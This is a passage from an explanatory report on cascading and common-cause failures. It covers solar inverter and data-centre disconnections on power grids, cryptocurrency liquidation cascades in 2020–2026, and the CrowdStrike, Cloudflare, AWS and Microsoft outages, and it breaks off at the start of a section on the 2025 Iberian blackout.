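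Another 450 MW or so stopped supplying current because the voltage fell below 90 percent of normal. These inverters stayed connected and returned to full output over about two minutes. The same short circuit triggered both groups. In simulations, a single fault could expose about 7,200 MW of Californian inverters to voltage below 90 percent.

The manufacturer of the inverters that misread the frequency agreed to add a delay of five seconds before they trip on low frequency and two seconds on high frequency. The delay is longer than a brief distortion of the wave, but short enough for the inverter to respond to a real fall in frequency. The voltage setting was harder to change. One manufacturer estimated that 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) describes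 how solar plants dropped out again during another California fire in October 2017. They dropped out twice more in the spring of 2018.

Texas had two similar events near Odessa. On 9 May 2021, a short circuit at a gas-fired power station reduced the output of solar plants up to 200 miles away. NERC put the total solar loss at 1,112 MW. pv magazine USA's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022) gives 1,178 MW, which is the figure for Blue Cut. The largest group, 389 MW, tripped because its inverters lost synchronization with the grid's voltage, and the next largest tripped because of high voltage. On 4 June 2022, another fault in the area reduced solar output by 1,711 MW. This time many inverters tripped because of excessive current or a sudden shift in the voltage wave.

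The Odessa inverters had several protective functions, many of them too sensitive to a brief fault, whereas the problem in Germany was a single setting, 50.2 Hz. Correcting one setting in Odessa left others that could trip the same plants. The remedy is ride-through, a requirement that plants stay connected during short disturbances, whichever function would otherwise trip them. NERC has written such a standard for inverters, PRC-029-1, and by December 2025 had a project to revise it, according to PJM (2025), the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states.

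### Small generators in the British blackout of 2019

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. An offshore wind farm and part of a gas-fired power station failed almost at once, removing nearly 1,000 MW of generation. National Grid ESO, which operated the British grid, had enough reserves to replace about that much.

The company estimated that small generators on local networks lost another 500 MW. Their settings were meant to detect when a generator and a few nearby customers were cut off from the main grid, which can endanger repair crews. About 150 MW tripped because lightning had shifted the timing of the voltage wave, a common trigger. Lost generation also made the frequency fall faster than 0.125 Hz per second, which tripped a further 350 MW.

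Another unit at the gas-fired station then failed, and the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz. Automatic load shedding disconnected about 1.1 million customers. The small generators were only part of the cause, but the reserves could just about have covered the loss if those generators had stayed connected. Britain has since raised the limit on the rate of change of frequency to 1 Hz per second, with a half-second delay, and stopped using timing shifts to detect separation.

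### Data centres that leave the grid

Large consumers of electricity can cause the opposite problem. When they disconnect together, the grid suddenly has too much power, and frequency and voltage rise.

On 10 July 2024 a protective device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia and caused a short circuit. Lines are usually set to reconnect automatically after a short circuit, because most are brief. This one was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect caused another. Voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than 0.07 seconds.

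About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid. NERC's *Incident Review* found that all of it came from data centres, whose own equipment had switched them to backup power. Batteries can carry a data centre through a short dip in voltage, after which it normally returns to the grid. But many data centres were also set to switch to backup power after three dips within a minute, and to stay on it until staff reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW disconnected at that moment and stayed off the grid for hours.

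The counting rule protects a single data centre from a supply that seems unreliable. Reconnecting a line automatically also makes sense, since it usually restores power quickly. Together they caused the loss, because the line's normal attempts to reconnect produced the pattern that made the data centres disconnect. The grid absorbed the loss easily, with frequency peaking at 60.047 Hz, and operators brought the voltage back down by switching off equipment that supports it.

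A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, after a 230-kilovolt line failed in northern Virginia. PJM reported that 2,970 MW of data centre demand disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand fell by about 3,800 MW. After the first group responded to a common trigger, the second responded to feedback, as generators in Spain did when they tripped on high voltage in April 2025. On these preliminary figures, the gain was about 0.37 (1,099/2,970), well below 1, but operators had assumed that data centres would stay connected through such a fault.

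Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the sites tripped together because companies had copied the same electrical designs from site to site. Each owner had good reason to be cautious, since switching to batteries costs almost nothing and losing power to the computers is very expensive. Savalia proposes abandoning the counting rules and asks utilities to publish how their lines reconnect, so that data centres can choose settings to match. Some existing sites cannot stay connected during a fault without new equipment, which could take years to install.

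Texas was quick to make ride-through (staying connected during a disturbance) mandatory. Regulators approved voltage and frequency requirements on 9 July 2026, effective from 1 August, according to the *PUCT Report* (2026) from ERCOT, the state's main grid operator. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that a data centre that trips during a disturbance could be ordered to disconnect from the grid.

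In May 2026, NERC issued an alert that required grid companies to take seven actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to disconnections that were too fast for operators to respond to. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by 31 December. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the proposed rules cover computing sites of 50 megawatts or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the commission in November.

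NERC's first standards cover matters such as computer models of data centres and studies done before they connect. They do not specify how deep or long a dip a data centre must withstand, because NERC (2026) wanted more technical work on whether to set one national threshold or several regional ones. PJM expects national minimum requirements in 2027. PJM (2026) proposed in its own September draft that sites already built or under construction should have until 1 November 2027 to comply, or until a year after they start operating if that is later. PJM could require an existing site to comply within 90 days if it was contributing to a cascading loss of demand.

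## Automatic liquidations in cryptocurrency markets, 2020 to 2026

Cryptocurrency lenders and exchanges sell a customer's assets when they no longer cover what the customer owes by a set margin. In 1987 brokers and clearinghouses first asked for more margin, but in cryptocurrency markets a program often starts the sale immediately, at any hour. These forced liquidations are routine, and in 2025 they amounted to less than 0.2 percent of the $85.7 trillion of trading in futures and similar contracts, according to CryptoSlate's *How $150 billion was liquidated from crypto market in 2025*. On a few days, though, they lowered prices enough to set off many more.

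### Loans that anyone can liquidate

Some cryptocurrency loans come from smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and hold the borrower's collateral. A smart contract cannot check a borrower's credit or go to court, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the debt and take some of the collateral at a discount.

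Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and borrows $15,000. With a threshold of 80 percent, the loan is open to liquidation when

0.8 × 10 × price of ether < $15,000

which means a price below $1,875. At $1,870, a liquidator might repay $7,500 and receive 5 percent more than that in ether, or about 4.21 ether. The borrower then has 5.79 ether left against a debt of $7,500, and the loan is safe until ether falls below about $1,620. But if the liquidator sells the ether to recover the $7,500, the sale pushes the price towards the next borrower's threshold.

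In *Liquidations*, Perez, Werner and colleagues (2020) studied Compound, then one of the most widely used lenders of this kind. They found that a price change of only 3 percent could make more than $10 million eligible for liquidation.

### Futures and unpaid losses

Much larger liquidations occur in perpetual futures, which are contracts with no end date for betting on a coin's price. Traders who bet on a rise hold long positions, and those who bet on a fall hold short ones. Regular payments between the two sides keep the contract's price close to the coin's.

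*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 as margin for a $10,000 long position. A 10 percent fall in the price would use up the margin, so the exchange closes the position after a 9 percent fall. If the price drops by 12 percent before the exchange can sell, the trader has lost $1,200, which is $200 more than the margin can cover.

Every long position has a matching short one, so the exchange owes that $200 to traders who bet on the fall. It first pays from an insurance fund, which it can build from margin left over after earlier liquidations. If the fund runs out, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which closes winning positions early and takes part of the winners' profit to cover the shortfall.

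Most exchanges choose which winning positions to close by multiplying each trader's percentage profit by the trader's leverage. A trader with a 50 percent profit and leverage of 10 scores 5, so the exchange closes that position before one with an 80 percent profit and leverage of 2, which scores 1.6. BitMEX was using this formula by 2016, and exchanges that handle more than 95 percent of perpetual futures trading now use it.

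Both kinds of liquidation depend on a price feed, also called an oracle, which gives the program the value of the collateral or contract. Most futures exchanges combine prices from several markets so that a few odd trades in one market cannot set off liquidations.

### From one forced sale to the next

Suppose a coin trades at 100, and every $10 million of forced sales lowers its price by 1. Exchanges will close $30 million of long positions when the price falls to 98, $20 million at 95, $10 million at 93 and $20 million at 88. Bad news then lowers the price to 97.

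| Price | Positions that exchanges close | Further fall |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | $30 million, threshold 98 | 3 |
| 94 | $20 million, threshold 95 | 2 |
| 92 | $10 million, threshold 93 | 1 |
| 91 | none, next threshold 88 | 0 |

The forced sales turn a fall of 3 into a fall of 9. If the news had lowered the price only to 99, there would have been no forced sales.

A trader who knew these thresholds could work out in advance that the price would stop at 91. Anyone can see the collateral and debt of a loan on a public blockchain. Most exchanges keep customers' positions private, but traders can still estimate many of the thresholds from the exchanges' published margin rules.

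This knowledge can make a cascade worse. A trader could sell at 97 and buy back at 91, as some did ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987, or sell just enough at 99 to push the price down to 98. But buyers who can see that the sales are mechanical could also stop the cascade early, as in Gennotte and Leland's model. In this example, they could place orders at 93, but they would need money ready on the right exchange within minutes.

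### 12 March 2020: auctions with almost no bidders

MakerDAO is a lending system on Ethereum that issues dai, a coin meant to be worth one dollar. In 2020 it auctioned the collateral of failed loans instead of selling it at a fixed discount. It relied on competition among automated bidders, called keepers, to get a fair price in dai.

On 12 and 13 March 2020, early in the pandemic, ether and bitcoin lost more than half their value within 36 hours. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that a rush of transactions then overloaded Ethereum. Fees rose sharply, and many attempts to add collateral or place bids arrived late or failed. Only about four keepers were active in the auctions. One, run by MakerDAO's own foundation, had technical trouble for several hours, and another ran out of dai. The other two won many auctions with bids of nearly zero because nobody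 outbid them.

About 1,200 loans failed, which led to 4,447 auctions, and the system ended up about 5.4 million dai short. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* estimates that bidders got more than $8 million of ether for essentially nothing.

The congestion was a common trigger because it affected all the keepers at once. The price of dai also created feedback. Borrowers needed dai to repay their loans and keepers needed it to bid, and the shortage pushed its price to almost $1.13, which made saving a loan more expensive.

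The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reports that the price feeds also failed to update in time as ether fell to about $88, although some loans were due for liquidation at around $100. MakerDAO thought the delay had helped by giving borrowers and keepers more time. But when a late feed catches up, many loans can cross their liquidation thresholds at once, which is hard for four bidders to handle.

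MakerDAO covered the loss by creating and selling more of its MKR token, at the expense of existing holders. The holders also voted to change the auction settings and to accept a dollar-backed coin, USDC, as collateral. They did not compensate the borrowers. Kjaeer (2021) concluded in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* that MakerDAO had apparently fixed most of the problems, but that its newly redesigned auctions needed further study.

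### 10 October 2025

In early October 2025, open interest, the total value of open futures positions, was at a record high. According to White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*, President Trump announced a further 100 percent tariff on Chinese imports at 20:50 UTC on Friday 10 October, after the US stock market had closed. Forced liquidations surged at once. In *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds*, the market data company Amberdata counts $6.93 billion of them in the next 40 minutes, including $3.2 billion in the single minute of 21:15.

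Amberdata puts the tariff news at 14:57 and asks why the cascade took more than five hours to begin. The simplest explanation is that the 100 percent tariff was announced later than that, as White reports.

Parts of Binance, the largest exchange, began to fail at 21:18. The worst minute on Hyperliquid, an exchange that records its trades on a public blockchain, was 21:19. Binance said prices were lowest between 21:20 and 21:21, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses*. By then few buyers were left. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that waiting orders had dropped by more than 90 percent. Bitcoin lost more than 10 percent, and many smaller coins lost 40 to 70 percent.

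A separate problem followed on Binance from 21:36 to 22:16. Traders there could use coins as margin, including USDe, which was meant to be worth a dollar, and two tokens tied to the value of other coins. Binance valued these using trades on its own order book. When USDe fell to $0.65 there, a trader with 10,000 USDe had only $6,500 of margin, although The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* reports that the price had barely moved on some other markets. Binance then liquidated positions that might have stayed open if it had used prices from several markets.

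In its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, Binance denied that these falls had caused the crash. If the times it gives are right, the main fall had ended about 15 minutes before them, so the denial is correct for the market as a whole. These falls could still have caused many of the later liquidations on Binance itself.

The exchange also said that its core trading systems had kept working. However, *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, reports that an outage prevented some investors from closing positions. No independent audit has settled the matter.

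### Why the totals differ

The most common estimate is that exchanges closed about $19 billion of positions within a day, in more than 1.6 million accounts. De Vos (2025) of CoinDesk Data reports that long positions made up $16 billion of this and that open interest fell from $217 billion to $123 billion. The $19 billion is the size of the positions, and their owners lost much less. In Chitra's example, a trader whose $10,000 position is liquidated loses about $1,000.

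Garcia Ocampo and colleagues call $19 billion a lower bound, because exchanges report at most one or two liquidations per second, however many occur. Hyperliquid, which publishes all of its liquidations, accounted for half the reported total but had only 5 percent of open interest before the crash. If every exchange had liquidated positions at Hyperliquid's rate, the total would have been close to $200 billion, or nearly all the open interest in the market. That is implausible, so Hyperliquid was probably hit harder than most exchanges as well as reporting more fully. Outsiders cannot calculate the true total, partly because Binance no longer releases individual liquidation records, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes.

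Amberdata counted only $9.89 billion in liquidations up to 03:00 the next morning. The cryptocurrency company Galaxy counted $10.08 billion over 24 hours on Hyperliquid alone, so Amberdata must have left out some exchanges, contracts or hours.

### Measuring the gain on Hyperliquid

Hyperliquid's public records made it possible to measure the feedback between forced sales and falling prices directly. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) calculates the gain by multiplying the price fall caused by each dollar of forced sales by the dollars of forced sales that a given fall triggered. The gain was about 0.03 the day before the crash, 0.2 from 20:50 to 21:20, and 0.14 over the next 50 minutes. A gain of 0.2 enlarges a shock by only a quarter.

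A second method gave a similar estimate of the gain. Forced sales that reached the order book totaled $733 million over almost 16 hours, including $644 million in the first half hour. If all the later sales were responses to those in the first half hour, the gain was about 0.12.

The gain was low partly because most forced sales never reached other traders. Hyperliquid's backstop, a pool of investors' money that takes over failing positions, absorbed 63 percent of these sales, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. Garcia Seuma predicts a higher gain on exchanges without a backstop.

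These figures cover only Hyperliquid. Because arbitrage links prices across exchanges, a forced sale there can lower the price on Binance and set off liquidations that the measured gain doesn't include. If five exchanges each added 0.195 to a shared gain, the total would be almost 1. The market as a whole may therefore have been much less stable than Hyperliquid looked on its own.

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the severity of the crash. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) argues that thin order books were visible beforehand. But Garcia Seuma tested measures of borrowing and liquidity before many price falls from 2022 to 2025, and none predicted how much forced sales would deepen a fall. The tests did not include a full map of the liquidation thresholds below the current price, which might be a better predictor.

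### Closing the winners' positions

According to *Inside the $19B Flash Crash* by insights4vc, Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging on 10 October for the first time in more than two years. Chitra, who works at the risk-management company Gauntlet, counted almost 35,000 closures of winning positions in 19,337 accounts. Losing traders owed about $100 million more than they had. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $52 million more from winners than it needed to cover this shortfall. An earlier version of Chitra's paper gave much larger figures because it counted the winners' deposits, as well as their profits, as money the exchange could take.

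In auto-deleveraging, the exchange closes losing positions directly against winning ones instead of selling on the order book. But this can harm traders who were not betting on a fall. Suppose a market maker owns $1 million of bitcoin and has a short position of the same size, so that price changes cancel out. In a crash, the short position makes a profit, and the exchange may close it. The market maker then holds unprotected bitcoin in a falling market and may sell it.

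BitMEX calls this the "ADL Feedback Loop" in a report quoted in Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash*. According to Cryptonewz (2026), BitMEX also blames the loop for market makers' withdrawal in the following months, which left order books at their thinnest since 2022. The explanation is plausible, but BitMEX is itself an exchange and does not separately estimate how much market makers sold because of the loop.

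Chitra proves that no auto-deleveraging rule can fully secure an exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders at the same time. The usual ranking can take a winner's entire profit while leaving a nearly identical trader untouched. Under the rule Chitra finds fairest, every winner gives up the same share of profit. If the shortfall is $100 and two traders have each made $100, both lose $50. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) instead proposes closing the positions whose removal most reduces the exchange's remaining risk. Researchers can test such rules against Hyperliquid's decisions but not Binance's, which outsiders cannot fully reconstruct, according to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026).

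### A structural failure or a passed test

White calls the crash "only a dress rehearsal" for a wider crisis, and BitMEX blames the way most exchanges were built. *October's crash shows crypto has come of age* takes the opposite view, that the market passed a severe test. Garcia Ocampo and colleagues found no major collapses afterwards, unlike in 2022, when the exchange FTX failed.

Both views have some support because they are based on different criteria. The exchanges stayed solvent, which is the purpose of liquidation and auto-deleveraging, but partly at the expense of winning traders. Their rules did little to keep prices orderly or buyers in the market. By the end of November, Hyperliquid had lost nearly half its open interest, but Binance's had returned to its earlier level, which is evidence against permanent damage to the whole market.

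Binance paid $283 million in compensation. It also added the three coins' redemption values to its price indices and set a soft minimum price for USDe. It had announced a similar change for two of the coins days before the crash, according to 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility*. The new indices should prevent a shortage of buyers on one exchange from wiping out good collateral, but they do not reduce forced selling when a coin falls everywhere. Garcia Ocampo and colleagues recommend that regulators require large exchanges that also lend and invest customers' assets to hold capital and cash reserves.

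### The fall of December 2026

The next large cascade started with doubts about the security of cryptocurrencies, which rely on cryptography to prevent theft. In early December 2026, government agencies and companies jointly urged businesses to upgrade their digital security, amid reports that AI laboratories had made major advances in cryptography. Cryptocurrency prices fell for days. Then, from about 5:30 p.m. New York time on Friday 4 December, bitcoin lost about 10 percent in 30 minutes, according to *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026).

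EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026) reports that exchanges liquidated $3.74 billion of positions in 24 hours, the fifth-largest total on record. Bitcoin fell 14 percent over the day, at least roughly as far as in October 2025, but reported liquidations were only a fifth as large. Even relative to the value of the whole market, which was by then less than half its 2025 peak, liquidations were less than half as large as in October 2025. This suggests that forced sales played a smaller part than in 2025, and that more of the selling came from owners who feared for the security of their coins.

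## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and other faulty updates sent everywhere at once

On 19 July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed because they had all received the same faulty file from CrowdStrike, an American company whose Falcon software detects and blocks attacks on its customers' computers. Unlike forced sales of cryptocurrency, the crashes did not set one another off.

### Why security software runs in the kernel

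The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full access to the machine. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why many security companies put part of their software there. Kernel software can observe every program that starts and every file that changes. It can load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do, and even an attacker with an administrator's rights has trouble switching it off. It can also be faster, for example at examining heavy network traffic.

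The disadvantage is that Windows can do little to contain a fault in the kernel. If an ordinary program tries to read memory that doesn't exist, Windows closes the program and keeps running. If kernel software does the same, the whole machine crashes and shows a blue error screen.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor, the Falcon software on each machine, in two ways. It released new code in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files of detection data, which describes attackers' latest methods, but did not release these in stages. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company updated the files several times a day.

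Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, defended the emphasis on speed in written testimony to Congress, published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025). He argued that a defender has to observe and act faster than the attacker, and that stopping an attack at one customer helps protect all the others. That benefit depends on many customers using the same system, which is also why one bad file could reach so many of them.

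### Twenty inputs for twenty-one fields

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that each of these detection rules had 21 fields. The sensor was supposed to compare each field with an input describing activity on the machine, but its code supplied only 20 inputs.

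The mismatch did no harm at first, because every early rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing input. CrowdStrike's automated tests also used wildcards in that field. The rules passed a stress test on 5 March, and the four that CrowdStrike released in March and April worked normally.

On 19 July the company released two more rules, one of which had a specific value in the last field. A program called the Content Validator checked them first, but it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, so it approved the file. The next time Windows notified the sensor of relevant activity, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It read a number from beyond the end of the list and used it as a memory address. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed.

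The flaw had therefore been on customers' machines for months, and the July file only exposed it. The earlier releases did not show that the last field was safe, because none of them had used it. A check that the requested item was in the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one on 25 July.

### Less than 1 percent of Windows machines

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it could crash only Windows machines that ran version 7.11 or later of the sensor and received the file in those 78 minutes. Mac and Linux computers did not use it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices.

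Airlines cancelled about 3,000 flights and delayed another 11,800, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. Hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres had trouble answering calls. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage affected a quarter of Fortune 500 companies and cost $5.4 billion.

The best measurements are for hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to detect ransomware attacks when the outage began. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that stopped responding, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. More than half were unrelated to patient care or could not be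 identified.

One set of outside scans found 128 outages in connections to patient records that day, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks, so coincidence could explain only a few of them. Such scans cannot prove that CrowdStrike caused each disruption or show whether staff found another way to work.

The crashes did so much damage, despite affecting a small share of the world's computers, because they were concentrated in large organisations. CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the Fortune 500 and 43 of the 50 US states. An organisation that buys security software usually installs it on most of its machines. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60 percent of some 14,500 devices crashed at ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina.

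Suppose a hospital ward has ten computers. If 1 percent of the world's machines failed at random, the ward would probably lose none, and if one did fail, a nurse could use another. If all ten run the same faulty software, the ward can lose all of them at once.

### Repairing machines by hand

Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed, because the file was still on their disks. A machine could restart, read the faulty file and crash again before downloading the corrected version.

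At ECU Health, a restart fixed most machines once the correction was available, and the staff advised users to try it twice. Technicians had to repair another 729 devices by starting each one in Safe Mode, which loads only basic software, deleting the faulty file and restarting. Some devices also required a recovery key because their disks were encrypted. About 250 workstations needed their software reinstalled.

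ECU Health recovered most of its devices within a day, partly because the file arrived just after midnight in North Carolina, when few people were working. Many of the servers that give staff access to patient records were therefore not in use and escaped the crash. Those that did crash loaded a clean copy of their software at every start, so restarting them was enough.

Microsoft had more than 5,000 support engineers working on the recovery, according to Microsoft (2024). The day after the crash, it released a tool that let technicians repair a machine by starting it from a USB drive. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair method on 22 July. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 percent of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week. It includes machines that never crashed, so it can't be used to work out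 what share of the crashed machines were working again.

### No shock from outside and no feedback

The common trigger on 19 July was a file that CrowdStrike had sent as part of its normal work, and there was no outside shock. The gain between machines was zero, since a computer without the file was safe even if every computer around it crashed.

The harm spread through services that relied on the crashed machines. A hospital whose own computers worked might still have to wait for test results, because several of the largest American laboratory companies had delays. ECU Health's patient records system kept running throughout, but staff could not open it from a crashed workstation.

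A trading halt or load shedding can stop a cascade partway through by interrupting the feedback between failures. A faulty update involves no such feedback, so disconnecting the first machines to crash does not save the others that already have the file. The company has to find the fault before the file reaches them.

### Staged rollout and the cost of delay

In a staged rollout, a company sends an update to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. CrowdStrike now releases detection data this way, to successively larger groups, and withdraws it if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to accept it.

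At the congressional hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell noted that the security company Symantec had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates gradually, moved code out of the kernel and added a way to restore a machine to a working state automatically.

Suppose a company has 10 million machines. It sends each file to 10,000 of them, then to another 100,000, then to a million and finally to the rest. It waits an hour after each of the first three steps and withdraws the file if it has seen at least ten crashes.

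| Fault | Crashes if sent everywhere at once | Crashes with staged rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes every machine within minutes | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Crashes one machine in 100,000 within minutes | about 100 | about 11 |
| Crashes every machine after three months | 10 million | 10 million |

The CrowdStrike fault appeared soon after a computer received the file, so even a very small test group would probably have exposed it. Staging does not protect against a fault that appears only after the last group has received the file.

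It also delays new protection by three hours for most machines in this example. In September 2024 CrowdStrike was still releasing 10 to 12 content updates a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024). At that rate, it would release about 40,000 in ten years. If one of those crashed 8.5 million machines, the average would be about 210 crashes per update.

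If staging prevents nearly all of those crashes and a break-in is only as bad as a crash, staging is worth the delay as long as the delay lets attackers into fewer than about 210 extra machines per update. If a break-in is 20 times as bad, the limit falls to about ten machines. The right delay therefore depends on how fast attackers move, and a company might reasonably shorten the stages when an attack is already spreading.

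### Moving security software out of the kernel

Microsoft also recommends that security software do less in the kernel. Only a small part would stay there to collect data and block attacks, and an ordinary program that Windows can restart would read the update files. Under this design, the July file might have stopped CrowdStrike's protection for a time but left the computer running. SecurityWeek's *Post-CrowdStrike Fallout* reports that Microsoft met security companies after the crash and promised new Windows 11 features that would let their products work outside the kernel. CrowdStrike supported the change, but wrote in August 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a strong security product could work without a kernel driver.

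David Weston, a vice president at Microsoft, thought safe deployment mattered more than whether software ran inside or outside the kernel. He told SecurityWeek that safe deployment could prevent outages in both cases, and that the choice between them was "a much smaller part of the problem". Microsoft can enforce safe deployment by refusing to sign the kernel drivers of companies that ignore it. The large outages of the next two years support Weston's view, because they began in cloud services and not in security software on Windows machines.

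### Cloudflare's oversized file, November 2025

The most similar outage was at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Every few minutes it sends all its machines a file that helps a model tell human visitors from automated ones. Like CrowdStrike's updates, the file goes out quickly because attackers keep changing their methods.

On 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its software allowed for 200 entries, well above the 60 or so it normally used. The new file exceeded that limit, and from about 11:20 UTC the software failed on machines across the network. An older version that some customers still used kept running but also went wrong, giving every visitor the score of an obvious bot. Sites that blocked bots would then have turned away many real people.

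Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to find. Every five minutes the system produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database it used, and sent it across the network. The network therefore kept recovering and failing, and staff at first suspected an attack. They restored most traffic by 14:30 and all services by 17:06. A second rapid configuration change, on 5 December, affected about 28 percent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026).

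By May 2026 Cloudflare had begun to release most configuration changes in stages and withdraw them automatically if errors increase. Its software also now keeps using the last good file when it cannot read a new one. This fallback barely slows updates, since a good file can still go out quickly and a bad one leaves the machine with slightly old data. The check that CrowdStrike added to its sensor has a similar advantage. Neither the fallback nor the check helps if the software can read the file but the contents are wrong.

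### Amazon's empty address record, October 2025

A month before Cloudflare's outage, automatic systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, deleted the address of DynamoDB, an AWS database that many other AWS services rely on. Computers find the database through DNS, the internet's address directory. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program regularly writes a new plan for DynamoDB's addresses. Three copies of a second program, in separate locations, carry out the plans, so that the work can continue if one copy fails.

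Late on 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but another copy had since applied a newer plan. The slow copy overwrote this with its old plan. The other copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which left the database in northern Virginia with no address. None of the copies could repair the record, so engineers had to restore it by hand. The fault could occur only because there was more than one copy, an arrangement meant to prevent outages.

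Restoring the address took just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14. A system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all at once. The queue was so long that attempts expired before they finished, and each expired attempt added a new one to the queue. The gain was therefore about 1, and the system made no progress until engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system.

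Later that morning, automatic health checks rejected new machines whose network settings had not yet arrived, which led other programs to take working equipment out of service. Engineers had to switch off the automatic removals. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity a failed health check can remove at once, and to accept less new work when queues are long. The second measure works like load shedding on a power grid.

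### Microsoft's July change, November 2026

The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 shows that a staged rollout can miss a fault. Drawing on the company's account, Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, reports that Microsoft began introducing the faulty change in July and that it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The fault appeared only when traffic was heavier and fewer servers were available. It was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had tested mainly on less powerful ones. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the servers in an important network gateway stopped responding.

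McLeod (2026), in *Inside the 24 hours that broke Microsoft*, reports that Microsoft's failover systems, which move work away from failed equipment, spread the problem. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and are handling 85. If one fails, the others take on about 94 each and keep working. If two fail, the remaining eight would have to handle 106 each, so they fail too. Power lines overloaded one another in the same way in 2003. The shared fault started the outage, but feedback through the failover systems made it much larger.

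*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine large outages between 12 and 17 November, including those at Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA). Bank executives and the NSA told Congress that the outages were connected with work to fix security flaws, which AI tools now find much faster. Hochstein notes that only the NSA's outage had been explicitly linked to such work. If the connection is real, companies must choose between testing and speed with ordinary software too, as CrowdStrike did, because each day of testing gives attackers another day to use the flaw.

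## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all their power. Equipment disconnected in a cascade, as in 2003, but the main cause was high voltage rather than heavy load on the lines. Digital Substation, a publication for grid engineers, puts the lost load at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoring supply took about 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

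ENTSO-E appointed a panel of 49 experts, who published the *Expert Panel Final Report* on 20 March 2026. It describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

### Why losing a plant can raise the voltage

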